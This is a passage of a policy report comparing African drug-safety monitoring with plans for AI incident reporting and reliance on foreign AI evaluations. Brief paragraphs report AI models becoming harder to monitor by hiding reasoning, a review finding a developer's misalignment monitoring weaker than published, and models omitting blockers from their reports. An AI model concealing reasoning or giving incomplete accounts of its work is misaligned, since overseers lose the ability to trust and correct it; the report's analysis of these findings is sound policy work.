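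The WHO-UMC scale also has a category, "unassessable", for cases that cannot be judged. If the committee has to put eight of its ten AI cases in this category because the developer would not release the logs, the ministry can publish that number and raise it with the company.

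## Pooling reports and expertise across countries

In the malaria example, one country's reports produced no signal, but two countries' reports together did. Besides case reports, some drug regulators share analysts, decisions about medicines, and alerts about dangerous products. Countries need a common format to share reports and national laws to give joint decisions effect. Alerts are useful only if the recipients can act on them.

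### Africa's share of the global database

By September 2015 the WHO's African Region had supplied 0.88% of the 11.8 million reports in VigiBase. By October 2023 it had supplied 1.1% of 36.5 million, according to Menang and colleagues. The region's reports quadrupled in those eight years, but reports from the rest of the world tripled, so the region's share hardly moved and remained far below its share of the world's population, about 15%. In August 2022 five countries (Nigeria, Eritrea, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana) accounted for 40% of the region's reports.

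Software may explain part of the growth. Of the 50 people whom Menang and colleagues surveyed, 32 said their national database was VigiBase or VigiFlow, the Uppsala centre's program for managing case reports. A pharmacist who enters a report there can send it to the global pool without retyping it. Another 12 used ODK, a general tool for building forms, and their centres probably have to convert reports before sending them on.

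Even a small African contribution can be valuable, as research shows for ivermectin, the parasite medicine that health workers in Ho gave to whole communities. In *Serious adverse reactions associated with ivermectin*, Campillo, Boussinesq and colleagues (2021) collected the serious reactions to worm medicines that countries had reported to VigiBase between December 2003 and July 2020, and ivermectin accounted for 667.

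Doctors already knew that ivermectin can harm people infected with *Loa loa*, a worm found in Central Africa whose larvae live in the blood. The drug probably paralyses the larvae, which can then block small blood vessels in the brain, causing coma and death. To check for this, the researchers counted reports of confusion, loss of speech, loss of consciousness or coma, which they grouped as encephalopathy, a disorder of the brain. These made up 55 of 573 ivermectin reports (9.6%), compared with 11 of 1,079 reports (1.0%) on the benzimidazoles, another family of worm medicines.

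They measured the difference with a reporting odds ratio, which compares the odds that a report on each medicine mentions the reaction:

(55 / 518) / (11 / 1,068) = 10.3

Here 518 and 1,068 are the numbers of reports that mention other reactions. After adjustment for age, sex, period and region, the ratio was 9.2. The researchers then calculated it separately for sub-Saharan Africa and the rest of the world.

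| | Sub-Saharan Africa | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reactions reported after ivermectin | 208 | 459 |
| Of these, encephalopathy | 32 | 23 |
| Commonest known reason for treatment in the encephalopathy cases | River blindness (30) | Scabies (8) |
| Adjusted ratio for encephalopathy (95% interval) | 27.1 (6.3 to 116) | 6.3 (2.7 to 14.8) |
| Adjusted ratio for severe skin reactions (95% interval) | 0.5 (0.05 to 5.0) | 6.1 (2.8 to 13.3) |

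The high African ratio fits what doctors knew about *Loa loa*. The ratio for the rest of the world is more surprising, because the worm is found only in Central Africa and most patients elsewhere could not have had it. Campillo and colleagues suggest that overdoses, or rare mutations in a gene that normally keeps ivermectin out of the brain, could explain these cases. African reports alone would have suggested only the worm as a cause. The finding was timely because many people in Latin America were taking ivermectin for COVID-19 without strong evidence that it worked.

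The African data are too sparse to estimate the risk of skin reactions precisely. The interval from 0.05 to 5.0 is compatible with a risk much lower or much higher than that of the benzimidazoles. The researchers also had to drop eight reports of skin reactions because the patients had taken ivermectin together with albendazole, a benzimidazole. African mass-treatment programmes often give the two together, so this probably removed more African cases than cases from elsewhere.

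The "Sub-Saharan Africa" reports in this table also come mainly from one country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplied 115 of the 208. An earlier analysis of 52 of the Congolese reports used counts of larvae in patients' blood and suggested that ivermectin may trigger the reaction even in people with fairly light infections.

Cameroon, by contrast, had no reports in the data, although it had given ivermectin to whole communities for 30 years and doctors had known of many cases there since the early 1990s. Countries must report serious reactions in these campaigns to the Mectizan Donation Program, which handles the donated medicine, but Campillo and colleagues could not establish how many of those reports also reach VigiBase.

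### Shared analysts

The African Union Smart Safety Surveillance programme (AU-3S) lets countries share both reports and the people who analyse them. Its pilot began during the pandemic, when African regulators had to decide on COVID-19 vaccines that companies had hardly tested on Africans. *The African Union Smart Safety Surveillance (AU-3S) Program Pilot* (McCarthy and Bhaskaran) describes how it worked in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and later Kenya, which have about 35% of Africa's population. The UK medicines regulator was the technical partner.

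Nurses and patients could report reactions through a phone app called Med Safety. Its form followed the WHO's standard form for vaccine reactions, so health workers needed less training. The programme put reports from the participating countries into one database, which ran on the UK regulator's system, and sent each report to VigiBase at the same time. Analysts could look for signals across countries almost as soon as reports arrived. Safety experts from the participating countries then met as a Joint Signal Management Group to check possible signals and recommend action.

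McCarthy and Bhaskaran write that the larger pool of data and the technical support helped countries identify risks faster. They also say African regulators could use African data to show that the vaccines were safe for African patients. Both work for the Gates Foundation, which funds the programme, and they do not compare the pilot countries with similar countries outside it. Reporting of serious illness after vaccination rose across most of Africa in 2021, so some of the improvement would have come anyway. The design is still useful to study because it gave countries a working group of analysts without requiring each to train a full team first.

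By December 2024 the programme had added the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda, bringing it to 12 members with about 60% of Africa's population. It had also moved beyond COVID-19 vaccines to products for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and maternal health. New members needed a functioning safety system, which is reasonable for a young programme but leaves out the countries that most need to borrow analysts. Eritrea, which has a very high reporting rate, was not a member either.

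A permanent committee, the African Union Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, is to replace the joint group and have one technical hub for vaccines and another for medicines. A new platform has already replaced the interim database, and the programme wants the African Medicines Agency to host its successor.

### Shared decisions

Regional schemes in Africa have mostly pooled decisions about whether to approve a medicine. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess applications jointly in 2013, under the name ZaZiBoNa, and other southern African countries joined later. Assessors from one country write the first review, assessors from another check it, and a joint meeting agrees on a recommendation. The East African Community has a similar scheme. Both schemes save small regulators a lot of reading, but a company still needs a separate licence from each country.

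The Caribbean Regulatory System serves some states with fewer than 100,000 people, where a full medicines regulator would make little sense. A small staff at the region's public health agency checks medicines that a larger regulator has already approved and recommends suitable ones to member governments. This is similar to relying on a leading foreign regulator, except that the states share the cost of checking. The system also collects reports of side effects and poor-quality medicines.

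The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, is the most ambitious of these bodies. Its treaty came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries ratified it, but the agency did not have a director-general until 2025. In February 2024 the African Union's Assembly asked AU-3S to design the framework for the agency's future safety monitoring. Once that monitoring begins, national regulators will still have to act on the agency's advice.

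### Shared alerts

An alert needs much less evidence than a statistical signal. In October 2022 the WHO warned all countries about four Indian-made cough and cold syrups that might be linked to kidney injuries and 66 deaths among children in The Gambia. Laboratories had found toxic industrial chemicals in the bottles. The WHO could issue the warning without calculating an expected number of reports, and regulators in other countries could immediately search for the same four products.

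The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a post-marketing alert system through which members' regulators can tell each other about unsafe or defective products, but an assessment found that they underuse it. One likely reason is that an alert mostly benefits other countries, which may never send a useful one in return. By the time a regulator issues an alert, it has usually dealt with the product at home, and the alert may embarrass a local manufacturer.

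### Why pooling stalls

Most regional schemes end in a recommendation, which each country must turn into a licence, a new label or a recall under its own law. Some countries have no law that allows this, and others have the law but, as the survey by Menang and colleagues suggests, no procedure for weighing benefit against risk. A country can therefore lack a settled way to act on even an excellent finding from a joint committee.

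Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to joint decisions than to shared reports. Companies submit their applications to regulators in confidence, so a joint assessment needs the company's agreement that several countries may read the file. Case reports are easier to share because national centres leave out patients' names, but a report of a rare reaction on a small island might still identify the patient to anyone who lives there.

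Medicines regulators have partly solved the language problem with MedDRA, a standard dictionary of medical terms. A coma reported in French gets the same code as one reported in English, so researchers can count them together. However, the written description of the case often remains in the original language, and an assessor needs it to judge whether the medicine caused the harm. A joint group therefore needs members who read several languages, and AU-3S considers language diversity when it chooses new countries.

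Regional bodies also depend on contributions that many governments pay late or not at all, so donors pay for staff and databases. The Gates Foundation funds AU-3S as a ten-year programme, but a continental service with one main funder is still fragile.

Countries sometimes send their reports to a different pool, which may explain Cameroon's absence from the ivermectin data. AU-3S avoided this problem by sending each report to its own database and to VigiBase at once, so the same one or two officials did not have to split their time between the two.

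### Plans for pooling AI incidents

At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he argued that knowledge about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use them also see serious failures and near misses. Many of these fall outside existing reporting duties.

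Countries that joined the pilot would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to find practical difficulties before considering anything larger. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, adds that participation would be voluntary and that any exchange should respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway announced expert talks among interested countries after the meeting, but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

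The proposal would pool reports, sensibly starting with a common format, and would include near misses, which drug reporting largely leaves out. But Wong based it on aviation, where trained crews know when something has gone wrong and recorders preserve what happened. A large hospital in Singapore might have comparable staff and records, but the mother in Kano who followed a chatbot's advice would not. If the first participants are rich countries with good records, they will also write the reporting categories, which may fit a clinic in northern Nigeria badly.

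The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint call issued in September, asked governments to share reports of serious AI safety incidents. It also asked them to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, which would be a way of pooling analysts. Lower-income states had little part in the diplomacy behind the call. When it appeared, Kenya was the only lower-income state, by the World Bank's classification, whose leader had signed. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, had also signed, and other leaders can still add their names.

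A third initiative, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to The Next Web, its signatories promised in November to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines.

Five organisations in poorer countries launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the founders, lists 15 member organisations in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), including Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The members are mostly research and civil society groups, so they can collect evidence and advise governments but cannot order anyone to withdraw a product.

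At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab announced five projects for the coming year, according to the session record in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026):

- tests of how well models work in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, as a basis for a better incident database;
- work on government purchasing of AI;
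- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an evaluation of AI tools for health workers.

Most of this would pool analysts, but the classification of gender harms would help countries pool reports, because it could standardise the terms for one kind of AI harm as MedDRA does for reactions to medicines. The Global Center is already working with community organisations on registers of such harms, through an African research hub that it leads with the University of Cape Town.

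The purchasing project comes closer to a shared decision than anything else in these plans. If ten governments put the same clause about activity logs into their contracts, a developer would find it harder to refuse. Each government would still sign its own contract, just as each southern African regulator still issues its own licence.

At the launch session, Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, said that leading AI companies had promised at the same summit to share usage data. If they publish it by country, a health ministry could compare the number of reports with the number of users, which is hardly possible now. Worldwide totals alone would be of little use to Malawi.

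Regional governments have done less than these groups. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said ASEAN needs institutional mechanisms to sustain AI governance across the region, and that rules are not put into practice without agencies to enforce them. ASEAN's alert system for medicines shows that setting up a mechanism is not enough if members do not use it. For Africa, the Global Center's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI safety institute and an early-warning system. These would pool analysts and alerts, but so far they are only researchers' proposals.

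| Plan | What it would mainly pool | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Reports, including near misses | Proposed, with expert talks to follow |
| September call by leaders | Reports and access to evaluators | Signed, with no shared system yet |
| Paris declaration | Alerts | Signed, with no deadlines |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Analysts and categories of harm | Launched, with five projects announced |
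| African AI safety institute and early-warning system | Analysts and alerts | Proposed by researchers |

### Start with alerts

The strongest reason to pool drug safety reports is statistical. Countries that pool AI incident reports may at first benefit more from alerts, because one reproduced fault is enough to justify a warning in every country that runs the same version with the same settings.

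Suppose a nurse in Senegal enters a child's weight in a dosing tool as "12,5" kilograms, with the decimal comma that French speakers use. The tool ignores the comma, reads 125 and suggests ten times the right dose. Nurses in Ghana could use the same tool for years without seeing this fault, because they write "12.5". Patients in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Mozambique would be at risk, because people there also use the decimal comma. An official in Dakar who reproduces the mistake could warn those countries the same day, in a message giving the product, the date of the test, the entry that causes the fault and an instruction to type whole numbers until the developer fixes it.

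The countries that most need such an alert may share a language, a way of writing numbers or a supplier rather than a border. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told the launch session that a phrase in some local languages for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". A chatbot that translates it word for word could miss an emergency. Chichewa is spoken in Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique, so a small panel of Chichewa-speaking midwives and engineers could check a maternal health chatbot for the ministries of all three countries.

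An alert about an AI tool is wasted if the health ministry that receives it does not know which clinics use the tool. A medicines regulator can look up a syrup in its register of licensed products, but few governments keep a similar list of AI systems, even of those their own hospitals bought. Before joining an alert network, a ministry should list the AI tools it has paid for or allowed into public clinics, with a phone number for each site. It also needs someone with the authority to tell clinics to stop using a tool.

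Some alerts cannot go to everyone in full. Publishing the exact request that makes a bank's chatbot reveal account details would help thieves, though publishing the entry that makes a dosing tool misread a weight does little harm. For sensitive alerts, members would need a short public version and a fuller one for named officials, which would require confidentiality rules like those that have slowed joint work on medicines.

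Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras pointed out at the launch that several AI safety networks are starting at once, and urged them to coordinate. In a small country, the same official would probably have to attend every meeting and fill in every form. With the AU-3S solution, the official could complete one form, and the software could send copies to whichever networks the country has joined.

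## Relying on foreign regulators and evaluators

Countries that pool their reports mostly share the work with neighbours that are equally short-staffed. A small regulator can also use the work of a much larger one, as it already does for most medicines.

### Reliance, recognition and copying

The WHO defines reliance as giving significant weight to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution when making one's own decision. The relying regulator remains responsible for that decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts a foreign decision without assessing the product again. Recognition usually requires a binding law or a treaty, and treaties are slow to negotiate because each side has to show that its system is as good as the other's.

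Copying has no official definition. For example, an official might read that the United States has restricted a medicine and send health workers the same warning, without checking whether the local product is the same or what patients would take instead. Reliance might have led to the same warning, and an official with only an afternoon may have no better option. But a regulator that has copied a decision can't defend it to a doctor who objects, and may not notice when the foreign regulator changes its decision.

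How much work reliance involves depends on how far the regulator wants to go. The WHO describes four levels for approving a new medicine.

| Level | What the relying regulator does itself |
|---|---|
| Verify the product | Checks that the medicine is essentially the one the foreign regulator assessed, with the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and intended use |
| Confirm that the conclusion applies | Also asks whether climate, local diseases or other common medicines change the balance of benefit and risk |
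| Abridged review | Also assesses some of the data, using the foreign report as a guide |
| Joint assessment | Shares a full review with other regulators |

Every level of reliance includes a check that the product is the same one the foreign regulator assessed. This matters because a company may make the European version of a tablet in one factory and the African version in another, and a European inspector has seen only the first factory.

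The main argument for reliance is the shortage of reviewers. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* analysed 205 products that the WHO had prequalified between 2009 and 2012. (Prequalification is a WHO review of quality, safety and efficacy that makes a product eligible for purchase by UN agencies.) Typically, four to seven years passed between a company's first application to any regulator and registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries, partly because each regulator repeated work that others had already done. For devices, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) similarly argues that regulators' resources are under growing strain as health technologies become more complex, and that regulators can save effort by using the work of trusted partners.

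Reviewers who don't have to repeat a foreign assessment can monitor harm, check what pharmacies are selling and inspect local factories, which foreign regulators won't do for them. A finance ministry might instead see reliance on Europe as a reason to employ fewer reviewers. The WHO warns against using reliance to cut resources, because judging whether a foreign conclusion applies locally takes experienced staff.

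### Forty-three days

On 23 September 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the use of rosiglitazone, a diabetes medicine best known as Avandia, because of heart risks, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that sales stop. *Actions of the National Regulatory Authorities in 10 Low- and Middle-Income Countries (2015)* tracked what ten other regulators did next. The two outside Africa acted within two weeks. The study confirmed dates of action for seven of the eight African regulators, and their median delay was 43 days, though individual delays varied a great deal.

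*Regulatory Reliance and Post-Marketing Surveillance Systems for Safe and Accelerated Introduction* (Nwokike, 2023) calls this delay the safety lag, a term modelled on "drug lag", the time a new medicine takes to reach poorer countries. Suppose that 20,000 people in a country take a medicine that causes one extra heart attack for every 250 years of use. During a 43-day lag, they would take it for a combined 2,400 years or so, which means about nine extra heart attacks. With a two-week lag, there would be about three.

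The study counted any communication from the regulator as an action, so a letter to doctors ended the lag just as a ban did. It also covered only one, unusually famous medicine, and warnings about others may get less attention. An assessment of five Asian countries, co-written by Nwokike, counted the safety problems that each country had learned of from outside and acted on. Thailand had two, while Bangladesh, Cambodia, Nepal and the Philippines had none.

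The 43 days were also a small part of the total delay. A widely publicised analysis had linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks in 2007, but the two leading regulators took until 2010 to act as firmly as they did. A country that relies on them inherits that delay too. Foreign regulators are sometimes very slow. France left benfluorex, a diabetes medicine that damages heart valves, on sale for 33 years, and it may have killed around 1,300 people, according to figures that Nwokike cites.

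Even on 23 September, a regulator could not have just copied the foreign decision, because the FDA and the EMA disagreed. The FDA kept rosiglitazone available to some patients under a restricted programme, which a country with few pharmacists would struggle to run, while the EMA wanted it off the market. A review for Namibia's medicines register, which Nwokike also describes, is closer to what the WHO means by reliance. It used foreign warnings, treatment guidelines and published studies to assess whether rosiglitazone added anything to the older medicines already registered in Namibia. The drug probably did not, except for patients who could not tolerate those medicines.

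In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after a re-analysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard treatment. A country that had copied the American decision in 2010 then had to decide whether to ease its own restrictions, without a sudden alarm to prompt the review.

### Getting medicines approved faster

Reliance should save the most time when a company applies to sell a medicine that a leading regulator has already reviewed. *Registration timelines of antiretroviral medicines in Ghana and Kenya (2020)* tested this for HIV medicines. Some already had WHO prequalification or the FDA's "tentative approval", which is for medicines that meet American standards but are kept off the American market by patents. Neither shortened the national review. The median review took nine months in Ghana and 25 months in Kenya.

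Nwokike, who took part in the study, notes that these medicines did not get a faster review. A foreign approval saves officials no time if they put every application in the same queue and read every file in full. Gaps in both countries' records may have hidden a small effect but probably not a large one.

The WHO's collaborative registration procedure is designed to solve this problem. With the manufacturer's consent, the WHO or a leading regulator sends its full assessment and inspection reports under a confidentiality agreement to the national regulator, which aims to decide within 90 days. Sixty-nine countries take part, according to a WHO press release in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2025).

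Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, received a positive opinion from the EMA in July 2025. WHO prequalification then took 36 days, including the company's share of the time, according to *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025). Zambia approved the medicine on 4 November after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe's review took 18.

Lenacapavir was not a typical case, though. Global health agencies badly wanted it, and experts from the Zambian and Zimbabwean regulators had contributed to the European assessment, so both regulators already had some knowledge of the drug. Zimbabwe had also joined the procedure's pilot in 2012, and its staff took part in WHO assessments and inspections, which *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits with speeding up the approval of two earlier products. Diagnostic tests may give a better idea of routine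 performance. WHO figures show 38 registrations through the procedure's version for such tests, taking an average of 71 days.

Regional schemes can also be quick until each country has to act. In the East African Community, companies received the result of a joint assessment within four to seven months. National approval was then supposed to take at most three months, but *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community* found that it took longer, and two companies were still waiting more than a year after a positive joint assessment. A newer continental list of assessed medicines has done better. Ten countries have approved medicines from it, in some cases within two weeks of the listing, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*.

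### The syrups in The Gambia

In June 2022, small children in The Gambia began to arrive at hospital unable to pass urine. A kidney specialist at the main teaching hospital in Banjul noticed the cluster and alerted the health ministry on 26 July. Investigators considered bacterial infection because there had been heavy floods, but many of the parents had also given their children syrups for fever, coughs or colds.

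The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the syrups, so samples had to go abroad. The tests found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals that destroy the kidneys. They can get into a syrup when a manufacturer uses a contaminated or mislabelled solvent. The WHO informed India's drug regulator on 29 September. It issued a worldwide warning about the syrups and the 66 deaths on 5 October, 71 days after the specialist's call. Health workers and Red Cross volunteers went door to door to collect the remaining bottles.

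The four syrups named in the warning came from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana. The state's regulator had licensed the company to make them for export only. India's health ministry said the syrups had gone only to The Gambia, and that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them. India did not then require a government laboratory to test cough syrups before export, so it left the testing to The Gambia, which could not do it.

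Since 1969 the WHO has run a certification scheme in which an exporting country can state whether it allows a medicine to be sold at home. An accurate certificate for these syrups might have prompted Gambian officials to ask questions, because it would have shown that India did not allow their sale, but it would not have shown that they contained the chemicals.

The exporter's regulator was not much help afterwards either. In December 2022 India told the WHO that its own tests of the syrups had found neither chemical, but the WHO stood by its results. Since June 2023 India has required a government test of cough syrups before export. In July 2023 The Gambia began requiring an inspection company it chose to test medicines from India before shipment.

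Reliance on foreign regulators failed here for general reasons. No leading regulator had seen the product, because the company had never sold it in their countries. Nobody abroad was monitoring the supply chain, which ran from a solvent supplier through a factory and an importer to shops around Banjul. The patients were all Gambian, so any cluster of kidney failure would appear in a Gambian hospital. *Substandard and falsified medicines in Africa* recommends that African regulators rely on each other more when they license medicines and also alert others to bad ones. Of these, The Gambia needed the alert, which depended on one doctor.

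Menang and colleagues point out that poorer countries increasingly make their own medicines, to cut costs and depend less on imports. Nobody abroad may ever assess those products, so the signals that a country finds in its own reports will matter more.

### What foreign evaluations of AI cover

A government that buys or allows an AI system built elsewhere can find a good deal of outside testing to rely on. As with medicines, it needs to ask what the evaluators tested, whether that is the same product being used locally, and whether the conclusion applies in its own country. Language is often the most important factor in that last question.

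Developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. These are the most detailed source and come out with the product, but the developer chooses the tests. Some cover African languages. For example, OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o reported scores for Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. The tests covered areas such as school-level science, truthfulness and reading comprehension, so a good score would not show that the model gives a mother in Kano safe advice about a dehydrated baby.

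The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several developers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that recent models more often solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. This finding is useful to a ministry that plans to let an AI agent run part of its payroll while a person checks the agent's reasoning, but it is almost irrelevant to a clinic's dosing tool.

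The European Commission gained powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Countries outside the EU benefit if the Commission makes a developer fix a fault in every copy of a model. But a restriction would apply to the European market, and the developer could keep selling the model in Dakar, just as countries outside Europe could keep rosiglitazone on sale after the EMA acted against it.

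Outside reviews of developers' own claims are perhaps the closest thing to a regulator's assessment report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting on unintended aims was low as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR (October 2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and it found the report far from adequate for ruling out the problem. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

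A ministry in Lusaka that read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have had a more positive picture than METR had. For lenacapavir, Zambia's regulator could receive the full confidential assessment because the manufacturer had agreed to share it. Lower-income states have no established equivalent for AI and have to rely on what developers and reviewers choose to publish.

| Source | What it examines | Local languages | Match with the local product |
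|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's tests of a new model | Sometimes, mostly for general ability | The underlying model at release |
| UK institute | Abilities and risks of the most advanced models | Not the main subject | General findings about several models |
| EU enforcement | Whether developers of general-purpose models obey EU law | Likely to focus on European users | The version sold in the EU |
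| METR's review | Whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claim of low risk | Not the subject | Anthropic's models as of July 2026 |

The hardest thing to establish is whether the local product matches the one evaluated abroad. Suppose a supplier sells clinics in northern Nigeria an AI assistant for midwives, built by adding its own instructions, a Hausa translation step and a table of local medicines to a well-known model. The model's system card covers none of those additions. The supplier could also switch to a cheaper model next year without telling the clinics.

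*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that current rules for advanced AI have a similar gap. They mostly apply to the trained model, but what a system can do also depends on how someone runs it. A developer can have the model try a problem many times and use the best result, connect it to tools and a memory, or compress it to fit on an ordinary device. A rural clinic with a poor connection might well use a compressed copy, which can behave differently from the original. Ansari also says regulators should plan for deployers who lie about which model is running. The ministry can at least ask suppliers to name the model and version in writing and to give notice of any change.

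How often an AI model fails can depend on the product it is used in. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the problem. A Kenyan firm that built a records system on one of these models would not get those instructions automatically. An official who read that the problem was smaller in Codex could wrongly assume that it was smaller everywhere.

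Foreign evaluations are still worth using for questions that depend little on language or place. Testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is expensive, and the answer is likely to be much the same in Accra as in London. But checking whether a tool understands how a Hausa-speaking mother describes diarrhoea requires tests in local languages, which a ministry cannot expect the UK institute or METR to run.

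Someone in the government also has to read these documents. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the national AI strategies of 13 African countries and rated the prominence of safety as low in six and high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. Strategies describe what governments intend and are weak evidence of their day-to-day work. But they also found hardly any systems for monitoring the longer-term risks, including those of increasingly capable models, that foreign evaluators such as METR spend much of their time on.

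### A new model everywhere on the same day

Drug lag had one benefit for the last countries to receive a medicine. Patients elsewhere had often been taking it for years, so its more common serious reactions were already known. Rosiglitazone went on sale in the United States in 1999, so a regulator that first considered it in 2008 could read about its link to heart attacks before deciding. That benefit is shrinking for medicines too, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed.

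AI products usually reach poorer countries no later than richer ones, and sometimes they arrive there first. Meta launched its AI assistant in Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe in April 2024, but in the EU only in March 2025, after a delay over European privacy rules. For those 11 months Malawi had no European experience of the product to draw on, and Europe could have learned from Malawi if anyone there had been collecting reports.

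Lower-income states cannot rely on foreign regulators to review general-purpose models before release, because neither the EU nor the United States requires these models to pass a government assessment first. Official and independent findings often come months later. METR, for example, published its review of a claim about July in October, and a developer may well replace a model within three months.

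A government can create its own lag for the systems it buys. It could let public clinics move to a new version only after, for example, three months of use elsewhere, and check in the meantime for complaints, foreign findings and corrections from the developer. This only works if the supplier keeps the old version running, and clinics would be exposed to that version's known faults for longer. The delay would not cover chatbots that people download themselves, and use in California would not reveal a fault that appears only in Hausa.

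AI companies can also fix a system in every country at once, which is harder to do with medicines. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o from its service worldwide within days, without Malawi's regulator having to act. After the Gambian poisonings, by contrast, volunteers had to search people's homes for bottles of the medicine.

A developer can only repair a fault it knows about, and is more likely to hear about faults that affect English speakers in rich countries. A repair on the developer's own servers will not reach a copy that a supplier has compressed and installed on clinic tablets. If the repair consists of new instructions in one product, as with Codex, other products built on the same model may keep the fault.

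An update also does not help people whom the old version has already harmed. If a dosing tool misread children's weights for six weeks, clinics need the dates so they can recheck the children they treated. If the developer fixes the fault without announcing it, clinics have no reason to check.

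## Active monitoring and local testing

AI developers can fix only the faults they know about, and foreign evaluators seldom test in languages such as Hausa. Some harms will therefore go undetected unless someone in the country looks for them. Drug programmes faced the same problem when they introduced new malaria and HIV medicines in Africa in the 2000s.

### Following everyone who takes the medicine

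Senegal introduced artemisinin combinations, a new class of malaria medicines, in 2006 and monitored their safety in all its public health services. *Safety monitoring of artemisinin combination therapy through a national pharmacovigilance system* (Thiam, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2013) reports that spontaneous reports covered 123 patients from 2007 to 2009. Such reports cannot show the rate of harm among treated patients.

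*Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) reports a test in the south-west of the country of cohort event monitoring, a kind of active monitoring that the WHO recommends. For nine years, trained staff at five rural health facilities recorded each patient's details, treatment, and any later health problems. The method includes problems whether or not anyone suspects the medicine caused them.

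*Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine* describes a similar scheme in Côte d'Ivoire for the medicine that the girl with the locked jaw took. Seven health centres enrolled malaria patients, who took their tablets at home without supervision. Three to ten days later, a community health worker visited and asked what had happened since. A local committee assessed each problem and watched for signs of a few serious reactions, including involuntary movements like the girl's.

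The home visit removes the weakest step in spontaneous reporting, because nobody has to connect the spasm with the tablets or find a form. It also produces a rate, such as two per 1,000 if four of 2,000 enrolled patients have spasms.

Active monitoring takes a lot of work. The Ivorian scheme needed 20 health centre employees and 70 community health workers for one district. A cohort of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. A reaction that affects one in 10,000 would require a cohort ten times as large, so detecting the rarest reactions still depends on spontaneous reports. *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa* suggests saving money by working in places where researchers already keep a register of every household. Staff could follow young children and pregnant women there for one to three years and check on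 them for a month or two after each malaria treatment.

A cheaper option is a sentinel site, one well-staffed place where workers actively look for harm on behalf of a wider area. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* describes one at Manguzi, a rural district hospital in South Africa, during the 2002 malaria season. Staff filled in a standard questionnaire for anyone who arrived with a suspected serious reaction to the new malaria medicine, was admitted with malaria, or had been treated for malaria in the previous four weeks. An international panel reviewed the cases for a possible link to the medicine. The researchers used the number of treatment courses distributed in the area as the denominator for the rate.

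That rate is a minimum because it excludes patients who died at home or went to another hospital. But nearly any health ministry could do a study like this with one hospital, a questionnaire and a figure from the medical stores.

### Counting births in Botswana

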